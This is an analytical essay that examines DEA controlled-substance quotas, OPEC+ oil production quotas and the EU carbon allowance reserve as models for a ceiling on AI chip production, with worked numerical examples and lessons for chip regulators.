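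If the individual quotas add up to more than the national total, DEA must cut them all by the same proportion. Suppose three companies qualify for 50, 30 and 20 kilograms, but the national quota is 80. DEA cuts each company's quota by a fifth, to 40, 24 and 16. If the first company has already made 45 kilograms by then, DEA subtracts the extra 5 from that company's quota for the following year.

A company can ask for a higher quota at any time during the year. Since 2012, there has been a faster procedure for shortages. If the manufacturer of a Schedule II drug on FDA's shortage list asks for a higher quota, DEA has 30 days to decide. It must grant the amount requested or explain in writing why the shortage doesn't require it, and FDA must publish the explanation. Federal law also requires a yearly report to Congress on how many requests DEA received, how long it took to review them and why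 it refused any.

### Inventory allowances

Companies need some stock to cover production problems and to keep selling at the start of a new year. DEA therefore adds an inventory allowance, which is a percentage of expected yearly sales, and subtracts what the company already holds:

manufacturing quota = (1 + allowance) × expected sales − current inventory

With a 50% inventory allowance, a company that expects to sell 100 kilograms and has 50 in storage would get a quota of 100 kilograms. If DEA lowered the allowance to 40%, the quota would fall to 90. The company could still sell 100 kilograms by drawing 10 from storage, and the next year's quota would return to 100 because the 40 kilograms left would match the new allowance. Lowering the allowance therefore reduces production for one year, while lowering the sales forecast reduces it for as long as the lower forecast lasts.

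DEA's *Management of Quotas for Controlled Substances and List I Chemicals* (2023) made this cut, from 50% to 40%, for companies that make active ingredients. It also set limits above which DEA suspends a company's quota and levels below which DEA will consider a request for more.

| Type of quota | Allowance | DEA suspends the quota above | DEA considers a request for more below |
|---|---|---|---|
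| Manufacturing, before the change | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| Manufacturing, now | 40% | 55% | 30% |
| Procurement, most products | 35% | 50% | 25% |
| Procurement, liquid injections | 50% | 65% | 40% |

DEA originally proposed a 30% allowance for everyone. Manufacturers objected that this would leave no margin to recover from a problem. Three companies supplied over 90% of the active ingredient for codeine, hydrocodone, oxycodone and morphine, and a pill maker cannot change suppliers without FDA approval. DEA replied that many pill makers already had a second approved supplier, but raised the allowances somewhat. It gave injections the largest allowance because few companies make them, contamination often leads to recalls, and hospitals closely supervise their use.

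The manufacturers also asked for evidence that large inventories lead to diversion. DEA conceded that there might be no published studies showing this, but it cited its own records of thefts from factories and argued that small thefts are easier to miss when a company has a lot in storage. The argument is plausible, but the change in the manufacturing allowance probably did little to reduce diversion or endanger supply. DEA's figures show that makers of active ingredients were holding only 39% on average, so a 40% allowance would not have required much of a reduction.

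DEA does not have to act while a company's inventory stays between 30% and 55% of its yearly sales. A similar range would be useful in a chip ceiling. A regulator that reacted to every small change in inventories would keep disrupting production, often in response to data errors.

### How the oxycodone quota grew

A 2019 review by the Justice Department's Inspector General found that the DEA had raised the oxycodone quota by more than 400% between 2002 and 2013. Opioid overdose deaths had been growing by about 8% a year since 1999. The DEA did not make a large cut until 2017, when it lowered the quota by 25%.

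An increase of 400% over 11 years is about 16% a year, so no single annual increase had to look extraordinary. The way DEA measured need helps explain why the increases continued. If doctors prescribe too much oxycodone, or dealers obtain it with false prescriptions, sales rise. If DEA treats those sales as evidence of medical need, it raises the quota in response to the misuse that the quota should be limiting, and manufacturers can supply still more.

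Congress responded in 2018 with the SUPPORT Act. For oxycodone and four other opioids, DEA must now estimate how much people divert, taking account of overdose deaths and abuse, and reduce the quota accordingly. If it raises the quota for one of these drugs, it must explain why the benefits to public health "clearly outweigh" the possible harm. DEA doesn't have to give a similar explanation for a cut, so the law makes it easier to lower these quotas than to raise them.

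DEA looks for diversion in prescription records. Its warning signs include excessive prescribing, patients who visit several doctors, and cash payments. Commenters pointed out that patients can show the same signs because their doctor has retired or they have lost their insurance. DEA believes such cases are too few to affect the estimate much.

Even with a perfect estimate, DEA would not know how to stop diversion by cutting production. Suppose patients use 95 kilograms of a drug and dealers obtain another 5. If DEA lowers the quota from 100 to 95, dealers may still get their 5 kilograms, because they may pay more or try more pharmacies than a patient in pain can. A chip regulator that cut production to offset smuggling would have the same problem, since smugglers in China have paid about 50% above the American price for banned chips.

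### Whether the opioid cuts reduced harm

DEA has cut most opioid quotas by about 70% since 2015, according to Anson. In its 2023 rule, DEA reported that opioid prescribing had also fallen, by 44% since 2016, without a significant rise in price.

The cuts probably didn't cause most of that drop, and seem mainly to have followed it. Over about four years, pill makers bought only 79% of their oxycodone quota, 74% for hydrocodone and 57% for hydromorphone. They would have used nearly all of their quotas if the limits had been forcing prescriptions down. Unsold drugs also piled up, and fentanyl inventories averaged 72% of yearly sales when the allowance was 30%. A stable price is also more consistent with falling demand than with restricted supply. DEA attributes the decline in prescriptions to new medical guidelines and its own enforcement work.

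Opioid overdose deaths did not rise and fall with the quotas. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, they rose from about 33,000 in 2015 to about 80,000 in 2021, then fell to about 55,000 in 2024. Illicitly made fentanyl, which no quota covers, caused most of them. Deaths from prescription opioids might have been higher without the quota cuts, so these totals don't prove that the cuts failed. But there is no good estimate of how many deaths the quotas prevented.

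It is also unclear how much harm the cuts did. Many patients told DEA that they had to visit several pharmacies to fill a prescription. Some commenters said that patients had died by suicide after they could not get painkillers, and others feared that people in pain would turn to illegal fentanyl. DEA replied that FDA listed no nationwide shortage of oxycodone or hydrocodone. Both accounts could be accurate, because distributors limit how much each pharmacy can order, so a pharmacy can run out even when there is no national shortage. Commenters said these limits had become stricter after legal settlements over the opioid crisis, and that pharmacies feared distributors would cut them off if they ordered more.

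Injectable opioids have been in shortage, and Premier (2025), which buys supplies for hospitals, warned that further quota cuts could make this worse. DEA answered that injections use less than 5% of the opioid quotas, so changing the national total does not usually help. Hydromorphone was an exception. Its exports rose by 142%, which contributed to a shortage in American hospitals, and in late 2026 DEA let manufacturers make more. It has also proposed raising the quota by 20.8% for 2027. Exports can cause a domestic chip shortage in the same way, which is why the H200 rule requires exporters to protect American customers' orders.

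### The stimulant shortage

In October 2022, the FDA announced a shortage of mixed amphetamine salts, the drug in Adderall. ADHD diagnoses had been increasing, partly because more patients could see doctors online, and some manufacturers had production problems.

In August 2023, the DEA and FDA wrote in a joint letter that manufacturers had sold only about 70% of their amphetamine quota in 2022 and could have made about a billion more doses. The agencies asked companies that did not plan to use their remaining quota to give it up so that the DEA could offer it to others.

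In October 2025, DEA nevertheless raised the quota for d-amphetamine, Adderall's main ingredient, from 21.2 million to 26.5 million grams, according to Filter's *DEA Raises Adderall Production Quotas for the First Time*. DEA denied that medical demand exceeded the old quota and said companies needed the increase to develop new products. That explanation is hard to reconcile with DEA's *Adjustment to the Aggregate Production Quota for d-Amphetamine (For Sale) and Methylphenidate* (2025), which gave as its legal basis a 30-day procedure for increases that are necessary to address a shortage.

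For 2026, DEA kept the d-amphetamine quota about the same and set the d,l-amphetamine quota at 24.2 million grams. The d,l-amphetamine quota was about 14% higher than DEA had first proposed, according to the newsletter article *Adderall Shortage Persists Into 2026* (mikethunderphillips, 2026). The quota for lisdexamfetamine, the drug in Vyvanse, was about 22% above the proposal. Anson reports that DEA has proposed higher stimulant quotas again for 2027.

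The increases did not end the shortage quickly. In May 2026, seven months after the d-amphetamine quota rose by 25%, the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists still listed mixed amphetamine salts as in shortage (mikethunderphillips, 2026, *The Adderall Shortage Is Getting Worse in the Ways That Matter Most*). Three companies had stopped making the ordinary tablets. A quota permits a company to produce a drug, but it doesn't give the company a reason to do so or fix problems at its factory.

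### How a shortage can occur below the ceiling

Patients can face a shortage while part of the national quota goes unused, because the unused part may belong to a company that can't produce. In this invented example, patients need 90 units of a drug and the national quota is 100:

| Company | Quota | What it could make | What it makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (has a factory problem) | 50 | 25 | 25 |
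| B (has spare machines) | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 75 |

The companies use only 75% of the national quota, yet patients are 15 units short. Company B has the machines to make those 15 units, but its quota is too small. Raising the national quota to 120 and dividing it in the same proportions would help a little, since B's share would rise to 36. Moving 15 units of quota from A to B would end the shortage without raising the total.

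B can ask DEA for more quota, but DEA has already allocated the whole national quota, so it must get some back from A or raise the total. A may hope to fix its factory and want to keep its share, and the statute has no provision for A to sell its unused quota to B. Even after B gets permission, it may need more active ingredient from a supplier that has reached its own limit.

Adderall is especially vulnerable because it needs two ingredients in the right proportions. It contains three parts d-amphetamine to one part l-amphetamine, its mirror image. Companies get this ratio by combining equal amounts of pure d-amphetamine and d,l-amphetamine, an even mix of the two forms. A company that runs short of one ingredient cannot make more tablets, even if it has plenty of the other. Separate quotas for logic dies and high-bandwidth memory could similarly leave companies with chip components they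 cannot use.

It is uncertain how much this contributed to the real shortage, because DEA treats companies' quotas as confidential and outsiders can't tell whether the companies with spare machines were the ones that had run out of quota. The agencies asked companies to give up unused quota, which suggests they thought it was at least part of the problem. DEA also says it can relieve a shortage faster by changing individual quotas than by changing the national total.

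When one manufacturer asked DEA for the data behind the quotas, DEA refused to release the confidential part. This confidentiality has an advantage, because shared production data can help companies keep prices high, as it may have done among Japan's chipmakers.

### Differences between medicines and chips

The DEA tries to set quotas high enough to supply all legitimate users but low enough to leave little for dealers. A limit on chip production meant to slow AI would cause shortages by design. The 30-day shortage procedure would therefore be very hard to copy, because chipmakers could nearly always use it to request a higher quota.

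The need for a drug also has a natural limit. A patient who takes two tablets a day won't take 20 because the price has fallen, so FDA can forecast use from the number of patients and their usual doses. An AI company, by contrast, would probably use ten times as many chips if it could get them. To estimate "legitimate need" for chips, officials would have to decide which uses of AI count. If they relied on past sales instead, they would repeat the oxycodone mistake much faster, because the world's AI computing capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, compared with 16% a year for oxycodone.

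Drugs are also used up much faster than chips. If DEA sets a quota 10% too high, companies can store the surplus, and the inventory formula subtracts it from the next year's quota. If a regulator allowed 10% too many AI chips, data centres would install them, and if 15% were retired each year, about half of the surplus would still be running four years later. A chip regulator would need to count the whole installed stock, as the European Union does with its carbon allowances, and not just what manufacturers have in storage.

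DEA's methods for gathering data should transfer better to chips. Everyone who legally makes or distributes these drugs must register with DEA, keep records of what they hold and report their sales. A chip register with similar duties would cover far fewer transactions, because people buy billions of pills but only millions of AI chips.

Dividing a quota would probably cause worse problems for chips than for drugs. Suppose a government gave Nvidia and AMD separate quotas, and AMD's new chip was delayed. TSMC might have the capacity to make more Nvidia chips but not be legally allowed to. Giving TSMC one quota for all its customers would avoid this, but TSMC would then decide which AI companies got chips.

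A regulator could instead take back unused quota halfway through the year and give it to companies that could use it. Companies might then rush to use up their quotas before the deadline by making chips that nobody had ordered. An inventory limit like DEA's would discourage this, provided it also covered chips that a company had sold to a friendly buyer for storage.

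## OPEC's oil production quotas

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) as a precedent for the chip quotas they propose. OPEC's members are governments that negotiate limits on their own oil output and can ignore those limits or leave. OPEC has no power over them like the DEA's power to suspend an American company's quota. A ceiling shared by several chip-producing countries would have similar problems.

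OPEC's founders modelled it in 1960 on the Texas Railroad Commission, a state regulator that set binding limits for oil companies (Colgan 2014, *The Emperor Has No Clothes*). To keep prices up, Texas cut companies' output from 76% of the state's capacity in 1951 to 27% in the early 1960s, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. OPEC began assigning formal quotas in 1982. Since late 2016 it has coordinated with Russia and other producers in a larger group, OPEC+, which now has 21 members.

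### How members set quotas

Each country has a baseline, the reference level from which it makes its cuts. Members negotiate a total cut and divide it among themselves:

quota = baseline − the country's share of the cut

If the cut is 10% for everyone, a country with a baseline of 4 million barrels a day gets a quota of 3.6 million. OPEC decides by consensus, so any member can block a change.

Ministers from the whole group normally meet every six months. A smaller monitoring committee meets every two months and can call a full meeting at any time. According to an OPEC statement published by Euro-Petrole, the committee judges compliance using "secondary sources" (outside estimates of output). Colgan notes that members' own figures aren't fully credible, because a country that exceeds its quota has a reason to hide it. Seven countries that made additional cuts in 2023 also meet every month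 to adjust their own quotas.

### Oil stocks as a guide

When OPEC+ began cutting output in 2017, it aimed to bring commercial oil stocks in developed countries down to their five-year average. Ministers used this target as a guide to how long the cuts should last, but still negotiated each change. Stocks are a useful signal because they rise when supply exceeds demand, so officials don't need to forecast either one.

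However, a five-year average rises when stocks stay high, so the measured excess can shrink even if nobody uses any of the surplus. Suppose stocks were 2,700 million barrels for three years and 3,000 million for the next two. The average is 2,820 million, so the excess is 180 million. If stocks stay at 3,000 million for another year, the average rises to 2,880 million and the excess falls to 120 million.

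A moving average would work even worse for the installed stock of AI chips. If that stock had grown 3.3-fold every year, its average over the previous five years would be only about 9% of its current size. A regulator could more sensibly compare unused stockpiles with current production.

### The price war of 2020

In early 2020, OPEC+ had cuts of 2.1 million barrels a day in place until March 31. The coronavirus was reducing demand, and on March 5 OPEC proposed cutting another 1.5 million until the end of June. OPEC members would cut 1 million and their partners 0.5 million, according to Oil Review Africa (2020).

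Russia refused for two reasons, according to Enerdata (2020). Russia could balance its budget with oil at about $42 a barrel, while Saudi Arabia needed about $84. Russia also didn't want to lose customers to American producers, who had no quotas. The talks collapsed on March 6. The old agreement was about to expire, so every country would soon be free to produce as much as it liked.

Saudi Arabia responded by announcing it would raise sales from about 9.7 million barrels a day to over 12 million in April, as *Oil Prices Resume Decline as OPEC, EIA Slash 2020 Forecasts* (2020) reports. On March 9, the price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark, fell 24% to below $35, according to the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook (STEO)* (2020). OPEC's statement to the IMF (2020) says prices were below $20 by late March.

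Saudi Arabia could not make up for that fall by selling more. Selling 9.7 million barrels a day at about $45 each, the price just before the price war began, would bring in nearly $440 million a day, while selling 12 million at $20 would bring in $240 million. The dispute caused only part of this loss, since the pandemic was behind much of the fall in price. The price war was also a slow way to drive out American rivals. The US government expected American output to fall only from 13.2 million barrels a day in May to 12.8 million in December.

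On April 12, OPEC+ agreed to cut output by nearly a tenth of the world total, according to Blas, El Wardany and Smith (2020), in *Saudi-Russia oil price war ends with OPEC+ deal to slash output*. Hydrocarbon Engineering (2020) gives the schedule:

| Period | Cut from baseline, in barrels a day |
|---|---|
| May–June 2020 | 9.7 million |
| July–December 2020 | 7.7 million |
| January 2021–April 2022 | 5.8 million |

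The first cut was more than six times the size of the additional cut that Russia had rejected five weeks earlier. Most countries' baselines were their October 2018 output, but Saudi Arabia and Russia each received a baseline of exactly 11 million barrels a day, which looks like a political compromise.

The expiry date made the failure in March much more damaging. Under the MIRI researchers' draft treaty, a deadlock would leave the old chip ceiling in place, so one failed meeting could not remove all limits.

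### The United Arab Emirates' baseline

By July 2021, demand was recovering and OPEC+ planned to raise output by 400,000 barrels a day each month. At that rate, reversing the remaining cut of 5.8 million barrels a day would take about 14 months. The plan also moved the agreement's end date from April to December 2022.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) supported the increase but would not accept the extension unless its baseline rose. Its baseline of about 3.17 million barrels a day dated from October 2018, and it had since invested in more capacity. Other countries called the demand unfair, delegates told S&P Global (2021).

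The dispute lasted two weeks. Argus Media's *Opec+ reaches deal to raise production from August* reports that the group settled it by raising five countries' baselines. Gulf Today (2021) gives the changes, which would take effect in May 2022:

| Country | Increase in baseline, in barrels a day |
|---|---|
| UAE | About 330,000 (to 3.5 million) |
| Saudi Arabia | 500,000 (to 11.5 million) |
| Russia | 500,000 (to 11.5 million) |
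| Iraq | 150,000 |
| Kuwait | 150,000 |

The UAE's complaint led to higher baselines for four other countries as well as itself, and no country's baseline was lowered. The UAE received about a fifth of the total increase of 1.63 million barrels per day.

If every country had to cut production by 20%, the new baseline would let the UAE sell about 264,000 more barrels a day, worth $6.7 billion a year at $70 a barrel.

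### Why capacity baselines reward building

The UAE's complaint was reasonable, because a fixed baseline penalises countries that invest and leaves quota with countries that can no longer use it. Some African members have lost capacity but oppose lower quotas, and Angola left in 2024 over its production target, according to The New Arab's *OPEC+ adopts plan for 2027 baselines ahead of July output hike talks*.

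Basing quotas on capacity creates another problem. Suppose two countries can each produce 4 million barrels a day and agree to limit their combined output to 6.4 million, divided in proportion to capacity.

| Capacity | A's quota | B's quota | Unused capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: 4 million each | 3.20 million | 3.20 million | 1.6 million |
| A: 5 million, B: 4 million | 3.56 million | 2.84 million | 2.6 million |
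| A and B: 5 million each | 3.20 million | 3.20 million | 3.6 million |

If country A expands its production capacity, it takes quota from country B. B can get it back by expanding too, but then both countries will have paid for wells they can't use. They will also have more than twice as much unused capacity as before, which would make it easier to flood the market if the agreement failed.

OPEC+ decided in November 2025 to set its 2027 production baselines according to members' capacity. Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) reports that outside consultants would assess capacity every year. The trade publication MEES (2025) expected this to help the group manage the market more effectively. The American firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton assessed most members' capacity, but Iran used its own data, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج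 مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026).

OPEC+ countries kept bargaining after consultants were hired to assess their production capacity. The consultants put Iraq's capacity at 4.92 million barrels a day, which Iraq says is too low. Business Today's *OPEC+ delays 2027 oil output decision as Iraq challenges production review* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan also objects to its figure and that Iraq has warned it may leave if its quota does not rise. On November 29, 2026, ministers endorsed the assessments as a reference but postponed setting quotas until June 2027. They gave dissatisfied countries until the end of March to continue talking to the consultants.

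The review also gives countries seeking a higher baseline a reason to overstate their output, although those trying to appear compliant still have a reason to understate it. Iraq reported producing about 4.9 million barrels a day in October, while outside sources estimated 4.49 million, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads OPEC+ production recovery toward pre-war levels* (2026). There is no evidence that the review caused this difference, but the difference shows why OPEC+ needs outside estimates.

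### Quotas in 2026

The UAE left both OPEC and OPEC+ on May 1, 2026, despite its higher baseline, saying it had reviewed its production policy and capacity. Gulf News' *5 reasons why UAE's exit from OPEC, OPEC+ is big* (2026) reports that the UAE wants to be able to produce 5 million barrels a day by 2027. Its quota was 3.41 million early in the year. By October it was producing 4.01 million, according to Mediafax's *Producția mondială de țiței a crescut în octombrie* (2026).

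The consultancy Wood Mackenzie also blamed the UAE's withdrawal on growing political tension with Saudi Arabia, according to Drilling Contractor's *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC* (2026). Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026) reports that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimated the departure could reduce OPEC's share of world crude output from 35% to 31%.

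War affected supply far more than quotas did. Fighting between the United States and Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and OPEC's output fell 27% in March. The seven countries that meet monthly raised their combined quota by 188,000 barrels a day each month from June to September. Nairametrics' *OPEC+ keeps November oil production unchanged at 31.01 million bpd* (2026) notes that supply rose by less than the quota, partly because some members lacked the capacity to produce more.

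The seven then kept their September quotas for the rest of the year, as Akpan (2026), in *OPEC+ holds December oil output steady to support market stability*, reports. Outside estimates for October, available for six of them, show how little most quotas mattered:

| Country | Quota (million barrels a day) | Estimated output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 10.48 | 9.19 | −1.29 |
| Russia | 9.95 | 8.67 | −1.28 |
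| Iraq | 4.43 | 4.49 | +0.06 |
| Kuwait | 2.68 | About 2.0 | −0.7 |
| Kazakhstan | 1.63 | 1.89 | +0.26 |
| Algeria | 1.01 | About 1.0 | About 0 |

Saudi Arabia reported producing 10.56 million barrels a day that month, which would have put it slightly above its quota, but supplying only 9.20 million to the market, according to The Tribune's *OPEC+ oil output rises 2.04 million barrels per day in Oct* (2026). The rest may have gone into storage. A chip agreement would similarly have to specify whether to count chips when factories make them or when factories ship them.

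OPEC+ has reversed the cuts it made in 2023, but a cut of 2 million barrels a day that it agreed to in October 2022 remains in place. Ministers did not say in November when they would reverse it.

### Overproduction and promises to compensate

OPEC+ cannot fine a member for exceeding its quota. Since 2020, it has instead asked overproducers to compensate by later producing less than their quotas.

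Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025) reports that six countries exceeded their targets by an average of 252,000 barrels a day from January 2024 to July 2025. That comes to about 145 million barrels. The countries promised to make up for the excess by June 2026.

OPEC measures this debt by adding up each month's excess in barrels a day, which gave a total of 4.78 million in summer 2025. In April 2026, the countries still planned to offset 3.80 million between March and June, according to TASS's *OPEC+ states to compensate for 3.797 mbd of excess oil production* (2026). Some of that may have been new overproduction, but they had clearly postponed much of the compensation. OGN reports that OPEC+ had also repeatedly revised an earlier plan because countries did not make the cuts they had pledged.

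Kazakhstan exceeds its quota by the most. In September 2025, it produced 306,000 barrels a day more than its target, while the other seven countries then in the monthly group were all slightly below theirs. Its output had grown because a consortium led by the American company Chevron had expanded the huge Tengiz oil field.

Kazakhstan's compensation plan, reported in Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries* (2026), would have required it to produce 669,000 barrels a day below its quota of 1.57 million by June, leaving only 0.9 million. Its output fell to 1.52 million in December 2025, but this was because of a drone attack on an export terminal and bad weather, according to OilReview's *OPEC+ посилює компенсаційні скорочення* (2026). The country's energy minister had already said that it could not yet fully keep to its compensation schedule.

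A small producer can profit from exceeding its quota even though the extra oil lowers the price for everyone. Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day at $80 a barrel, and every additional 1% of supply lowers the price by 10%. A country that keeps to a quota of 1.6 million barrels a day earns $128 million a day. If it produces 1.86 million, the price falls to about $77.90, but its revenue rises to about $145 million. The lower price reduces the revenue of a country selling 9.2 million barrels a day by about $19 million a day.

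### Whether quotas reduce output at all

Colgan argues that OPEC has had little or no effect on how much oil its members produce. He used four tests:

- **Joining.** Countries' output grew at almost the same rate in the five years after they joined OPEC as in the five years before.
- **Cheating.** From 1982 to 2009, the nine main members together exceeded their quotas in 96% of months, by an average of 10%.
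- **Changes in quotas.** These explained only 1.8% of the month-to-month variation in the nine members' combined output.
- **Depletion.** OPEC members extract a smaller share of their reserves each year than other countries do. But the difference was no longer statistically significant once Colgan accounted for factors such as reserves per person and investment risk.

The last test matters most because it estimates what members would have produced without OPEC. Colgan found that members other than Saudi Arabia produced 6.6% less than his model predicted. Even if OPEC caused the whole difference, the reduction would have been about 2% of the world market in 2009.

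Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Michael Levi criticised some of these tests. He questioned whether the joining test, which Colgan borrowed from research on trade agreements, suited oil producers. The cheating test is weak because OPEC may set quotas low, expecting members to exceed them, as Colgan acknowledges. Levi found the third test more persuasive. But quotas often stay the same from month to month while repairs, storms and strikes change output, so quotas could affect output over a year and still explain little of its monthly variation.

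Levi's *Does OPEC Matter?* also includes a response from Colgan, who restated his claim to say that there is no good evidence that OPEC is a cartel. Saudi Arabia may still influence prices by itself, and Colgan found weak evidence that it does. The Cato Institute (2023) similarly called OPEC "more a political club than an effective oil cartel".

Colgan's data end before the creation of OPEC+, whose compliance has sometimes looked much better. In June 2021 the group reported 113% conformity, meaning that its members had cut 13% more than they had promised. Conformity is the share of the promised cut that members made, whereas Colgan compares output with quotas. If a country with a baseline of 10 million barrels a day promises to cut 1 million but cuts only half that, its conformity is 50%, though its output is less than 6% above its quota.

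High conformity doesn't prove that the quotas caused the cuts either. In October 2026, the six countries in the table were producing 2.9 million barrels a day less than their combined quotas, largely because of war and damaged infrastructure. The strongest evidence that agreements can affect production comes from the spring of 2020, when Saudi Arabia announced a big increase in sales after talks failed and then accepted a large cut. But demand had collapsed by then, so producers would have had to cut output even without a deal.

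### A ceiling agreed among chip-producing countries

OPEC members share a financial reason to limit output, yet many still exceed their quotas. A ceiling on AI chips might also raise prices, but its main purpose would be to reduce risks that affect every country. A government that exceeded the ceiling would gain computing power, and perhaps a military advantage, while the rest of the world shared the added risk. Higher chip prices would not offset that incentive, so the agreement would need other benefits or penalties to keep governments within the limit.

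Countries that agree to limit chip production could penalize overproduction in ways that OPEC cannot. Kazakhstan can keep pumping oil without Saudi Arabia's help, but Taiwan's factories need Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory. Countries could withhold these from a member that exceeded its quota, and a shortage of memory would reduce output within months.

Monitoring should also be easier than it is for oil, because so few factories make AI chips. But governments would need legal power over the companies that run those factories, as Texas had over its oil producers, or there would be little reason to trust their promises to limit production.

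Concentration also makes each member more important. OPEC could lose the UAE and still account for 31% of world crude output, but a chip agreement without Taiwan would cover very little of the world's production, so Taiwan could demand a great deal in return for staying. Producers outside the agreement would also be a problem, as American oil companies were for Russia in 2020 and South Korean memory makers were for Japan in the 1980s. The most likely outside producers of AI chips are Huawei's suppliers.

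Basing quotas on fab capacity would encourage countries to build fabs they were not allowed to use fully. Basing them on past output would favour Taiwan and anger the United States and Japan as TSMC opened new fabs in those countries, much as the 2018 baselines angered the UAE. Members could reduce this conflict by agreeing in advance how each country's share would change when new fabs started production, while keeping the total fixed.

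Chip regulators would gain less than OPEC+ from meeting every month. Saudi Arabia was able to raise its output by 1.18 million barrels a day in a single month in 2026 because it had idle wells. A change in how many wafers fabs start takes about four months to affect chip shipments, so a regulator that met monthly would make its next three decisions before seeing the effect of the first.

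## The European Union's reserve of carbon allowances

The European Union (EU) adjusts its supply of carbon allowances by formula, whereas OPEC+ ministers negotiate every change in their quotas. Each spring the European Commission, the EU's executive, calculates how many allowances companies have saved. That total determines how many allowances governments will hold back from auctions over the next year, without anyone having to agree to the number. A chip regulator could use a similar rule to lower its ceiling when companies hold many unused chips.

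Under the EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies must hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. They receive some allowances free and buy the rest at auction or from each other. The EU caps how many allowances it issues and lowers the cap every year. Companies can save unused allowances for any later year.

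By the start of 2013, companies had saved about 1.75 billion allowances, roughly as many as they needed for the whole of 2018. Eunews' *ETS* (2026) attributes this to the 2008 financial crisis, which had reduced production and therefore emissions, and to companies' use of large numbers of international credits in place of allowances. The price of an allowance fell below €10 in 2012 and averaged €5.80 from 2013 to mid-2017, according to *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox* (Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl, 2021).

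### How the reserve works

In 2015 the EU agreed to create the Market Stability Reserve, an account for allowances that governments withhold from auctions. Under the original design, every withheld allowance would eventually have returned to the market, so companies had no reason to expect fewer allowances in the long run, and the price stayed low. In 2018, before the reserve had started operating, the EU raised the withholding rate from 12% to 24% and decided to start cancelling some of the reserve's allowances in 2023.

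The Commission now applies these rules to the surplus at the end of each year:

| Surplus | Change to auctions over 12 months |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | Withhold 24% of the surplus |
| 833–1,096 million | Withhold the amount above 833 million |
| 400–833 million | None |
| Below 400 million | Auction an extra 100 million from the reserve |

Companies keep all the allowances they have saved, because the Commission reduces only the supply of new ones. It also cancels any allowances in the reserve above a limit, which has been 400 million since May 2023.

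Officials chose to release 100 million allowances at a time because this was about 5% of yearly emissions, according to *A Stationary Mean-Field Model for Carbon Market Stability Reserve* (2026). The campaign group Sandbag (2026) estimates that emissions had fallen to 1,139 million tonnes by 2025, so the same release would now be nearly 9% of a year's emissions.

### The latest calculation

The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) adds up all the allowances and credits that have entered the market, including the 1.75 billion saved before 2013, and subtracts verified emissions and a few voluntary cancellations. In millions:

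surplus = 20,592.9 − 19,569.4 = 1,023.5

This was below 1,096 million for the first time, so the 24% rate did not apply:

amount withheld = 1,023.5 − 833 = 190.5

Governments will auction 190.5 million fewer allowances between September 2026 and August 2027. The year before, the Commission withheld 275.5 million, or 24% of the surplus of 1,148 million.

The surplus is a small difference between two very large numbers. If recorded emissions since 2013 were wrong by 1%, the error would be about 196 million tonnes, more than the amount withheld. The Commission can use this formula only because companies must have their emissions verified and every allowance is recorded in an official registry.

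Even with good records, people disagree about what to count. Sandbag puts the number of allowances in circulation at 874 million. Had the Commission used that figure, it would have withheld only 41 million. Part of the difference between Sandbag's figure and the official one may come from airlines, since the official formula leaves out their net demand for allowances before 2024. In July 2026 the Commission proposed including that demand, which would lower the official surplus by about 173 million.

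### Jumps at the thresholds

Before a 2023 revision, the Commission would have withheld no allowances if the surplus was 832 million, but 200 million if it was 834 million. Gerlagh and colleagues showed that a jump like this makes the market harder to predict. If companies expect a high price, they emit less and save more allowances. The extra savings can push the surplus over the threshold, and the resulting cut in supply produces the high price they expected. If they expect a low price, the surplus stays under the threshold, supply isn't cut, and the price stays low.

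In one simulation, starting prices of €21.00, €21.30 and €21.40 were all consistent with the same demand, but the highest led to the cancellation of nearly 200 million more allowances than the lowest. That is enough to cover about as much carbon dioxide as the Netherlands emitted in 2019.

A large company might also profit from the jump. If the surplus were going to be just under 833 million allowances, the company could buy enough of them to raise the price slightly. Other companies would then emit less, which would push the surplus over the threshold. The Commission would cut supply, and the company could sell its allowances at a higher price. Gerlagh and colleagues raise this as a risk but do not report that anyone has done it.

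The 2023 revision removed the jump. When the surplus is between 833 million and 1,096 million allowances, the Commission now withholds only the amount above 833 million, which reaches 24% of the surplus at the upper threshold. Under the old rule, it would have withheld about 246 million allowances this year instead of 190.5 million. But the revision also made the response steeper between the two thresholds, where each additional allowance that companies save now reduces auctions by a full allowance, compared with 0.24 before.

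The amount released still jumps at the lower threshold. The Commission would release nothing at a surplus of 401 million allowances, but 100 million at a surplus of 399 million.

### Effects on the surplus and the price

The surplus fell from 1,654 million allowances at the end of 2018 to 1,023 million at the end of 2025, and the EU has cancelled more than 3 billion allowances. If the cancelled allowances had all reached the market and emissions had been the same, the surplus would now be over 4 billion. Companies would have emitted more because allowances would have been cheaper, but the reserve still removed a large part of the surplus.

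Roughly half of the cancelled allowances came from earlier one-off decisions and from allowances the EU had never handed out, rather than from the formula. The reserve already held about 1.64 billion allowances at the end of 2018, before the formula had withheld any. These included 900 million that the EU had decided to keep out of auctions in 2014–2016.

It is harder to tell how much the reserve raised the price. Allowances averaged €16 in 2018 and cost €88.86 at the end of October 2026, according to nettg.pl's *Ceny uprawnień do emisji CO2 wzrosły w październiku o 5 proc*. The Polish analysts it cites attribute the latest increase mainly to expensive natural gas, which leads power companies to burn more coal and therefore need more allowances. The EU has also made the cap fall faster.

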